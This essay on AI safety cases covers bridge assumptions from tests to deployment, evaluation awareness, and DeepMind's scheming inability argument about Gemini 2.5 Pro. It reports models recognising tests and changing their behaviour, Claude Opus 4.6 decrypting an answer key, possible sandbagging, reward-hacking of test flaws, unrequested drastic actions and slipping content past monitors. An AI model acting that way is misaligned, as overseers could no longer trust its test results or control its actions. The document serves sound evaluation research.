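| The total variation distance between use and tests is at most t | tested risk + t | 0.021 if t = 0.02 |

Replacing U(x) with the larger number k × T(x) in the sum for deployment risk gives the limit for the ratio warrant. Total variation distance is the largest difference, over all sets of situations, between how often a set occurs in use and in tests. If t is 0.02, a kind of session that makes up 5% of the tests makes up at most 7% of real use. The gap between deployment risk and tested risk is greatest when the agent always fails in the situations that are more common in use and never fails in the others. The gap then equals the total variation distance, so it can never exceed t.

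How much further testing helps depends on which warrant the company has. If k is 10, the company can meet its limit of 1 in 100,000 by showing that the tested risk is at most 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million clean sessions. If it knows only that the distance is at most 0.02, no amount of testing will be enough, because the upper bound on deployment risk can't fall below 0.02.

The ratio warrant has a different weakness. It is false for every k if even one situation, such as a full disk, occurs in use but never in the tests. The distance warrant can still be true in that case. If full disks are the only difference between the tests and real use, and they occur in 1 of every 10,000 real sessions, t is 0.0001. The warrant then allows exactly the extra risk that the full-disk agent causes, which is ten times the company's limit.

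A combination of the two is often more realistic. The company could assume that no situation is more than ten times as frequent in use as in tests, except for some situations that together make up at most 1 in 10,000 real sessions. The deployment risk is then at most 0.0001 plus ten times the tested risk, or 0.0101 in total. This lets the company allow for a few untested situations and still benefit from more tests.

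All these limits also depend on the assumption that f(x) is the same in tests and in use. This holds only if the description of a situation includes everything that affects the agent's behaviour. If the agent reacts to invented customer names and the company describes sessions only by task and disk space, T and U may match while the agent behaves differently in use. The agent's own actions also affect which situations it meets. An agent that writes large temporary files will fill disks more often than the human engineers whose records the company might use to estimate U. The limits also hold only if the warrant is true, and the company must separately judge how probable that is.

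### The coding agent's argument with the bridge written out

With a ratio warrant, the company's argument might look like this:

- Claim 1: within the scope below, the agent deletes production data in at most 1 in 100 real sessions.
- Claim 2: in sessions like the tests, the agent deletes production data in at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
- Evidence: the logs of 3,000 test sessions, and a report on how many deletions the log checker misses.
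- Warrant 1, from Claim 2 to Claim 1: no kind of session is more than ten times as frequent in real use as in the tests, and the agent behaves the same way in a given kind of session whether or not it is a test.
- Reason for Warrant 1: a comparison of the test tasks, table sizes and disk levels with six months of records from customers' systems.
- Scope: this version of the agent, with its present permissions, working on database maintenance for existing customers. The agent can't start a session if the disk is more than 80% full.
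- Defeater 1.1: the disk fills up during a session. Open.
- Defeater 1.2: the agent recognises tests by their invented customer names and is more careful there. Open.
- Defeater 1.3: the test accounts had read-only access, so the agent could not have deleted anything. Answered: an engineer used a test account to delete a table by hand.
- Expiry: Warrant 1 lapses after six months. It lapses earlier if anyone changes the model, its instructions or its permissions, or if monitoring finds a kind of session more than ten times as frequent as in the tests.

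The evidence is the same as before, but the claim is now a thousand times weaker. A company that learns this before release may decide to test more, restrict the agent further or not release it. Under Assurance 2.0, the company could not yet rely even on this weaker claim, because either open defeater, if true, could change the decision.

The engineers can also use the defeaters to decide what to do next. They can fill a disk midway through some test sessions and replace the invented names with realistic ones. The two-line version at the start of this section gave them no reason to do either.

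The expiry condition covers changes that nobody could have tested in advance. If the supplier updates the model, the company has to argue for Warrant 1 again, even if every customer uses the agent as before. The condition only works if the company learns about updates, so the company may need a contract that requires the supplier to announce them.

### What AI developers write down

Developers publish much less than this about their assumptions. At least 12 companies now have frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. The number more than doubled in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*,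 scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, with overall scores from 8% to 34% and a median of 18%.

One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria is closely related to bridge assumptions. It covers assurance processes, which they define as measures that give positive evidence that a model will not cause harm even if it has dangerous abilities. For full marks, a framework must state the key technical assumptions behind those measures and justify them with stress tests. Their examples are that no model hides its abilities undetected, and that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers.

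| Score for stating key assumptions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Meta |
| 10% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

A score of 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the subject. Google DeepMind's framework says that its assurance processes depend on assumptions, for example about how a model tends to behave, but doesn't specify them for particular processes. Meta's framework says that a deceptive model could make evaluation results less reliable.

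Stelling and colleagues also looked for the bridge between a company's thresholds and its acceptable level of risk. A framework typically says that if a model reaches a given level of ability, the company will apply safeguards of a given strength. The company then assumes that a model with that ability and those safeguards poses an acceptable risk. None of the frameworks demonstrated that this assumption holds. Google DeepMind's again scored highest, at 50%, because it gives reasons that connect its security levels to particular threats.

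Some frameworks change the wanted property instead of supporting the bridge assumption. OpenAI's and Anthropic's both had clauses that allowed the company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's said that if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the total risk. "We add little risk" is easier to support than "the risk is acceptable", but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

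The scores measure what companies commit to in one kind of public document. Stelling and colleagues did not count model reports, research papers or internal safety cases, where a company might reasonably state assumptions about a particular model. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. Even so, a general policy could at least require every safety case to list its assumptions, and the low scores suggest that few of the policies do.

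Companies may find bridge assumptions hard to support because, as Bengio and colleagues conclude, it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm. They attribute this partly to models changing too quickly for anyone to test safeguards under realistic conditions. Developers respond by combining several safeguards, so that if one fails another may still work. To quantify the combined protection, a developer needs an assumption about whether the safeguards fail together. For example, if two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the safeguards fail independently, but 10% do when the same attacks defeat both.

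### The dispute over what a safety case is for

Safety engineers and AI alignment researchers disagree about how much of a system's history a safety case should cover. Alignment researchers mostly write safety cases to support a decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues, who take the engineers' side, argue that a safety case should begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system goes out of service.

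Feakins and colleagues mainly argue that a system's safety depends on how it was developed. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests such as firing birds into a running engine are only one part of the safety case. They think AI safety cases too often amount to the developer saying that it looked for problems in the finished model and found none. They say no other safety-critical industry would accept that.

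They also argue that alignment researchers are relying on a reputation that safety cases earned in other industries, since the usual reason for using them in AI is that they have worked in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. That record no longer supports the practice if AI developers keep the name but drop the methods.

Lee and colleagues, who are not party to the dispute, explain that the alignment researchers' most important reason for their approach is that nobody writes a full specification of what an AI model will do, and developers discover many of its abilities only after training it. Developers therefore have to study the finished model, whereas an engineer can work out a good deal about an engine from its design. Release is also a clear point at which somebody must decide whether to go ahead. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on AI safety cases is one of the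 main targets of the criticism, concentrated on that decision and noted that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training.

Some alignment researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that developers should publish reports on risk instead. According to Feakins and colleagues, he worries that safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk, and that engineers have long criticised "paper safety", in which a safety case is used merely to approve a decision already made. This reply is fair but incomplete. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case from the same engineering tradition, so following that tradition does not guarantee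 that developers will avoid paper safety.

The two sides may also want to establish different properties. British safety law often requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. To support that claim, a developer has to compare the safeguards it chose with the ones it rejected. Many alignment researchers instead want to know whether the chance of a catastrophe is below some fixed level. A developer could meet the British standard and still leave a risk that most people would consider far too high, if nobody yet knows a practicable way to reduce it.

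The engineers' demand for a full history is valuable for bridge assumptions because it brings in evidence about training that test logs lack. But this evidence needs warrants too. In one of Feakins and colleagues' examples, a developer can't remove everything about dangerous weapons from the training data, so it trains the model on human ratings of its answers, then adds training that teaches the model to reason about safety rules. Finally, the developer decides whether to accept the remaining risk. To judge that risk, it has to know how each measure changed the model's behaviour in use, and at present the main way to find out is to test the finished model.

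## Does good behaviour in tests carry over to deployment?

Good behaviour in tests often carries over to deployment, but a company can count on it only if three premises are true:

- The system that customers use is the system that the company tested.
- The situations in the tests resemble those in real use.
- The system behaves the same way whether or not it can tell that it is in a test.

Any one of these premises can be false while the other two are true. For instance, the company with the coding agent might test it on perfect copies of customers' databases and then release it with different instructions. Even if a reviewer gives each premise a 95% probability, the probability that all three are true could be as low as 85%.

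Good records provide much of the evidence needed to show that the tested and deployed systems are the same. Making test situations realistic takes much more work, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a model has noticed that it is being tested.

### Did the company test the system that it deploys?

Customers never use a model by itself. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express this as

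B = f(M, S, C)

where B is behaviour in deployment, M is the model's learned parameters, S is the surrounding software and C is the context. S includes the model's standing instructions, its memory and its tools. C includes who the users are, what they ask for and who supervises the work. Anyone who tests a model has to choose some S and some C. The result carries over only if deployment has the same S and C, or if the differences don't affect B.

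Their example is two systems that advise clinicians using the same model. One returns the model's first answer to each question, such as one about a drug interaction. The other requires the model to ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone gives the same result for both, so it can't show which system is safer.

That is a thought experiment, and only measurement can settle how much S matters for a particular model. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore ran three models with four sets of instructions and collected 180 transcripts. Two people scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check the answer, without knowing which instructions the model had received. Instructions written to encourage this kind of help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with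 all four sets. Llama 4 Scout's score changed little, and it did best as a plain chatbot.

A safeguard that works with one model may therefore do nothing with another. If the coding agent's instructions include "ask before you delete a table", the company has to test that instruction again when it switches to a newer model. The experiment is small, with about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, and it measured help with checking, not harm. But none of the 16 published benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues examined measured this property.

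Tests can still provide evidence about deployment despite their argument. If a company tests the model inside the software it will ship, only the context can differ between testing and deployment. Tests of a model alone also provide some evidence, because the surrounding software sometimes makes no difference, as with GPT-4o here.

A company that rents its model may not know which system it has tested. In June 2026 a tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through Google's own service and through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models. Both sets were sent at the same time, with identical instructions to be as helpful as possible. Eleven other AI models graded the replies. The median grader rated 57% of the replies through OpenRouter harmful, against 12% of those through Google.

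The version number didn't explain the gap. OpenRouter offers customers two routes to this model, which it labels as different Google services. Both reported the same dated version, but the model explicitly agreed to about 27% of the requests on one route and only a few per cent on the other. The rate of explicit agreement for that version through OpenRouter also fell from 57% to 19% within twelve days.

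The tester couldn't see what caused these differences, which might be hidden instructions, the routing or the model itself. The results cover one model and one intermediary, and 36 of the 100 individual decisions changed when the tester repeated the OpenRouter run. The two routes gave similar results on the most dangerous requests, such as those about explosives and poisons. OpenRouter's version complied with 2 of 14 and Google's with 1. Nearly all the differences were on requests about things like fraud and hacking. The tests show that the gap can be large, but not how often companies would encounter a large gap.

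For the coding agent, this means a model's name and version are not enough to identify the tested system. The company should also record the route, date, instructions and settings. It should regularly repeat some tests on the service its customers use, because the supplier may not announce a change that it doesn't count as an update, even if its contract requires it to announce updates.

### Do the test situations resemble real ones?

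Developers often look for misbehaviour with automated audits, in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of every command the tested model runs. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, works this way. No real server or database is involved, so an audit can contain details that would never occur in real use.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily models can tell audits from real use. They gave the tested model pairs of transcripts, each with one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit. It would be 50% if audits were indistinguishable from real use.

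They then tried to raise it in two ways. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and they repeat this once. Another copy of the tested model then picks the version that looks most like real use. The second method, used only for coding tasks, runs the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code.

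| Tested model | All tasks: standard audit | All tasks: critique refinement | Coding tasks: standard audit | Coding tasks: real coding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, although the gains from real coding software were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. All four models could still pick out most of the audits. Weaker models are easier to fool. In a separate run with a different auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the standard audit over the real transcript 66% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so 3% of the time. An audit that is realistic enough for current models may therefore not fool later, more capable ones.

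Audits may stand out because their tasks are odd. For example, few real users give a coding agent a chance to copy itself to another server. To remove this difference, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and let the auditor simulate the rest. With the better of the two methods, the win rate was still below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the simulation itself makes audits recognisable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic, so odd tasks matter too.

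More realistic audits also produced different findings. In the standard audits, harmful requests were usually made openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused them. In the refined audits, a plausible manager asked for similar harm as part of routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along more often, even when it had noted the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in the refined audits. Much of its misconduct in the standard audits consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined audits didn't create the dramatic situations that led to them. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a company can't correct for this with a fixed safety margin.

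One drawback of the refined audits is that they strayed further from the behaviour the auditor was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to run longer audits, in which the auditor could go back and try other approaches. The worst branches of those audits contained more misconduct than the refined audits but were less realistic. A company looking for faults to fix might prefer the longer audits, while a company estimating how its agent will behave in use has more reason to choose the more realistic refined audits.

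Another approach is to reuse real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which a new model continues conversations that users had with an earlier one. The new model showed signs of knowing it was being tested about as often as models do in ordinary use. Developers can also check predictions from these replays against what happens after release. A company that has no customers yet can't use this method because it has no conversations to replay.

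Even a realistic task can give a misleading result if the set-up around it differs from real use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples, mostly from tests of what models can do:

- GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the software around it condensed earlier parts of the session, so that the model kept the details it needed. Without this feature, a test would understate its ability.
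- The British government's AI Security Institute raised the amount of text that models could process in its simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces into which models divide text). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger limit.
- METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. When it stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

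OpenAI recommends that testers state which claim a test is meant to support and describe the software around the model, the budget and the checks for such distortions. It also asks outside testers to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding software, because many people will use them that way. OpenAI doesn't try to settle how testers should measure a tendency to misbehave.

The same differences could easily affect the coding agent. If customers leave the agent running overnight but each test session stops after an hour, the tests miss the later hours, when disks are most likely to fill up. If the customers' software automatically retries failed commands and the test software doesn't, a deletion that failed harmlessly in a test might succeed on a retry in deployment.

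### How do researchers measure evaluation awareness?

A model can distinguish a test from real use without saying so, and it can say so without acting differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates these as recognising an evaluation, verbalising that recognition and acting on it. Researchers have four main ways to measure recognition:

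- They ask the model whether it is in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while it was doing the original task.
- They read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, usually with another AI model as the judge. This gives a lower bound, because the model may recognise a test without writing about it.
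- They show the model a test transcript next to a real one, as in the realism win rate. Ahlqvist and colleagues consider this closer to an upper bound, since a model that can tell the two apart on request may not do so unprompted.
- They look for the distinction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text.

The rate at which models write about being tested varies widely. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots. Among episodes in which the model returned its reasoning, the reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 14% of those with hazardous tasks and 10% of those with harmless ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The rates may be rising. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a post on the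 forum LessWrong, cites work by the company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute in which newer open-weight models wrote about being tested more often than older ones.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models write with their internal activations. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Let a(x) be the model's activations, at a chosen layer, at the end of prompt x. They computed

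v = average over the pairs of [a(real-user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)]

and scaled v to length 1. The score of a new prompt x is the product a(x) · v, and a low score means that the prompt looks like a test to the model. They then scored real conversations and questions from a published honesty test. In each model's best layer, a randomly chosen conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

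The models rarely wrote about the difference between tests and ordinary conversations, and the judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Prompts with test-like scores were also hardly more likely than others to produce replies that the judge flagged. A company that only reads its agent's reasoning could therefore miss most of the distinctions the agent makes. But the scores may partly reflect style, because test questions differ from ordinary conversations in style as well as purpose.

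The judge's instructions can also greatly change the measured awareness rate. On a scale from 0 to 3, about 3% to 6% of the replies from the fine-tuned Olmo 3 models scored above zero. When Heidari and colleagues had the same replies scored from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% did. In *SayDo*, three ways of labelling the same reasoning gave similar rates on hazardous tasks (14%, 17% and 16%). Two developers may therefore publish different awareness rates because their judges differ, even if their models behave alike.

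### Does noticing a test change what a model does?

None of these measurements shows that test results are misleading. Results mislead only if models behave differently when they notice a test, and sometimes they apparently don't. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning showed clear signs of awareness in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. It still answered almost every question correctly. That is only partly reassuring, because a model that recognised a test for deliberate underperformance would have a good reason to answer correctly. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that exam-like wording made another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, write longer reasoning but didn't consistently improve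 the model's accuracy.

Santos-Grueiro showed that a language model's behaviour can depend completely on a cue that it is being tested. He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to give one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. On prompts it hadn't seen, the model gave the intended label 100% of the time.

When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Most of the drop came from the two thirds of replies that contained no valid label, though Santos-Grueiro treats it as a measure of how uncertain the model's policy is. Of the 960 replies with a valid label, 959 had the evaluation label, whichever setting the announcement described. The model had learned to respond to particular words rather than to the idea of a test.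 The experiment is only an existence proof, but it suggests that testers should vary the wording of their standard instructions.

To study models that nobody trained to behave differently in tests, researchers have changed the models' awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training intended to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. They edited the models' reasoning to add or remove statements about being evaluated. According to Heidari and colleagues' summary, the models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned an evaluation. Some of the improvement after the training may therefore have come from greater awareness of tests rather than better values. Awareness also rose during training that was meant only to improve the models' abilities.

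Other experiments have had similar results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of them made the model write less about being tested and misbehave more. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how far models' own values bias their answers, added a note to the start of each prompt telling the model that this was an evaluation of its behaviour. With the note, almost all the models wrote more about being tested and showed less measured bias.

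These experiments share a weakness, since their interventions may change more than a model's awareness of being tested. Suppressing a feature for fake content could also make a model less suspicious of harmful requests in general. A note about an evaluation might make a model more careful, just as a reminder to check its work would. The experiments still show that test results can depend on such cues, which is enough to cast doubt on the third premise.

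Test awareness is harder to deal with when the model doesn't write about it. Another LessWrong post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that researchers who examined the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace in its reasoning. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals. Heidari and colleagues cite another case from Anthropic's 2026 reports, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model wrote about being tested so often that the results wouldn't be reliable.

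Opus 4.6 is also an unusually clear example of a model acting on its recognition that it is being tested. In a test of 1,266 difficult web searches, it twice failed to find an answer by legitimate means, concluded that it was being evaluated, identified the evaluation and decrypted the answer key. It made 16 other attempts that failed.

Noticing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) increased or reduced test awareness inside several models, and the effects on safety differed in size and direction. How the model interprets the test seems to matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the test as a check on its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the test as a check on its limits. A coding agent that treats a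 test as a harmless exercise might delete database tables that it would leave alone at a real company.

Some studies find that awareness of being tested has little effect on a model's behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that benchmark behaviour changed little. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, removing every transcript that showed awareness changed the main comparison by at most 0.002 for any model. The conflicting results come from different models and tasks, so a company would have to try such interventions on its own agent rather than adopt the finding that suits it.

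### How much can test results still predict?

The evidence is more favourable to testing than a list of failures suggests. Ahlqvist and colleagues, who work on making audits more realistic, think that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. Ordinary faults are also less likely than deliberate misconduct to depend on whether a model thinks it is being tested. If the coding agent misunderstands how a customer's backups work, it will probably make the same mistake either way. Tests in realistic conditions should therefore be a good guide to such faults.

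For misconduct that might depend on awareness, the company can work out how much its tests are worth in the worst case. Suppose that the agent never deletes production data when it notices a test, and that it notices a share q of the test sessions. Clean sessions in which it noticed provide no evidence about the others, so m sessions are worth only

m × (1 − q)

If the agent notices that it is being tested 14% of the time, the rate in *SayDo*'s hazardous tasks, only 2,580 of the company's 3,000 clean sessions count as evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't notice. The 95% upper bound on its deletion rate in such sessions is then about 1 in 860, slightly worse than the original 1 in 1,000. If it notices 98% of the time, as Opus 4.8 did with the standard audits when asked, only 60 sessions count and the bound is about 1 in 20.

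This calculation assumes that the sessions the agent recognises as tests are otherwise like those it doesn't. If it recognises tests mainly when it has an opportunity to do damage, the remaining sessions will offer little such opportunity, and even 2,580 of them may provide little evidence about the risk. The company would learn more from a few dozen sessions that offer a real opportunity for damage and that the agent can't distinguish from a customer's work.

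## Does failing test tasks show that a model cannot cause severe harm?

Failing test tasks shows that a model cannot cause severe harm only if two assumptions are true. A model that fails the tasks must lack the ability they are meant to test, and the harm must be impossible without that ability. Safety researchers call this kind of reasoning an inability argument. Developers find it attractive because it seems to avoid the question of motives. If a model cannot cause some harm, nobody has to find out whether it behaves well only when it notices a test.

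Suppose the company with the coding agent argues that the agent can't permanently destroy a customer's data. The agent would have to delete the tables and also break into the backup system, and it failed all 20 test tasks that required breaking into one. This argument assumes that the agent can't get into the backups without the skill those tasks tested, and that the data can be restored if the agent only deletes the tables. Both assumptions could be false. A customer may have left the backup password in a file that the agent reads, so the agent doesn't need any skill at breaking in. Or the backups may have stopped working months ago, in which case deleting the tables is enough.

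### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, which contains a detailed inability argument about scheming. A model schemes when it is misaligned (has aims its developer did not intend) and pursues those aims covertly. Phuong and colleagues considered three threats from a model that a company uses internally: it could sabotage code, research or people's decisions. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming.

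The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without being noticed. Situational awareness has three parts: knowing facts about language models and how companies train, deploy and oversee them, using those facts to achieve a goal, and seeking out new facts about the present situation. In outline, the argument is:

1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
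2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

If H means that the model can cause severe harm, T that it has the stealth and W that it has the awareness, the same argument is:

H → (T and W)

not T, or not W

therefore not H

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any error must be in the premises.

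Phuong and colleagues support the stealth part of the first premise by comparing AI systems with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If a company oversees its AI systems at least as closely, a model would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. They cite expert consensus for the awareness part.

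They support the second premise with 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. They compared the model's stealth results with those of people who did the same tasks, and set a pass threshold for the awareness tasks.

The argument therefore has two bridge assumptions:

- From tasks to ability: a model that does worse than people on the stealth tasks, or fails the awareness tasks, also lacks that ability in deployment.
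- From ability to harm: a model that lacks either ability cannot cause severe harm.

### What the test results support

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, the method that requires a warrant for every step, and judged how strongly each test result supported DeepMind's claims.

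They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Their judgement differed greatly from task to task:

| What the stealth task involves | Value as evidence that the model lacks the ability |
|---|---|
| Hiding the traces of an unauthorised action | Among the strongest of the five |
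| Getting prohibited content past an automated monitor | Among the strongest of the five |
| Breaking rules strategically over a long task | Limited, because a model that plans badly would also fail |
| Finding a pattern in the oversight | Weak evidence against the claim |
| Influencing a person's decision | Weak evidence against the claim |

The decision task is hard to interpret. Models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, which doesn't suggest inability. But the reviewers think the task measures persuasion more than stealth, so the result doesn't show that the models are stealthy either. The later RobotCorp study by Barrett and colleagues, which reused DeepMind's argument, also reports that the comparison with people was reversed on two of the five stealth tasks.

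The reviewers count the 11 awareness tasks as about three distinct tests, because nine of them require the model to realise that it can't finish its work unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Suppose that a model with basic awareness would still fail any given test half the time, perhaps because it gives up too early. It would fail all of 11 independent tests about once in 2,000 tries, but all of three independent tests once in 8. Failing every test would therefore be strong evidence of inability if there were 11 independent tests, but rather weak evidence if there were only three.

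A model can also fail a task for reasons other than a lack of awareness. It might understand its situation but use the tools badly or not act on what it understands. Most of the tests cover a single session, whereas a deployed agent may have a memory and learn about its surroundings over weeks. The reviewers again found moderate support for the claim about the tasks and weak support for the claim about deployment.

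A test meant to show that a model cannot do something harmful can be too hard. If hiding the traces in DeepMind's task takes more skill than hiding a flaw in a real program, a model could fail the task and still be able to hide the flaw. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their tasks may be too specific, because the settings differ greatly from real code or research sabotage.

Motives also matter for these tests, even though an inability argument appears not to depend on them. DeepMind's conclusion is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned, so the tests would have to be informative even when a misaligned model takes them. Such a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this, it would have to recognise the test and work out which result would help it. A model without situational awareness presumably couldn't do that, but a model with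 it could produce the same failures. The reviewers object that DeepMind didn't use any method to rule this out. Their objection doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging, and they don't claim that it was.

The "or" in the second premise means that the model only has to lack one of the abilities, but this protects the argument less if the evidence for both claims shares a weakness. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the reader can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one. If a single flaw, such as sandbagging, would invalidate both sets of tests, the figure could be as low as 80%. The RobotCorp study lists this shared weakness as an open defeater of high severity, because both claims rely on the same kind of test.

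The reviewers also object more generally that engineers who build systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around 1 in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a black box alone. Kaur calculates that it would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. An inability argument could replace those trials, because a model that can't do something will never do it, but the argument requires near-certainty that the model lacks the ability, and 16 tasks can't provide that.

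### Can a model cause severe harm without stealth?

Even perfect evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth would rule out severe harm only if causing it requires that level of stealth. DeepMind's diagram of the argument includes the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for it. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, which they call an intuitive analogy.

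They then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got past ordinary controls and into a system with a great deal of power, without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

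These examples are weaker than they look because Knight Capital's loss doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Phuong and colleagues didn't define the term, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million.

Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's reasoning concerns deliberate harm by a scheming model. CrowdStrike's update shows that a harmful change can get past the controls, and a saboteur who submitted the same change could later call it a mistake. But the accident doesn't show that somebody could get such a change through on purpose. A saboteur would have to know in advance which flaw the reviewers will miss and how much damage it will do, and repeated attempts might attract attention.

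How much this reply helps DeepMind depends on what the conclusion covers. The paper's text is mostly about harm from scheming, but the top-level claim in the diagram covers severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model. The reviewers asked DeepMind about the claim before they started, and understood the wider wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If the wider wording is intentional, accidents count, and the CrowdStrike outage is a good counter-example to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

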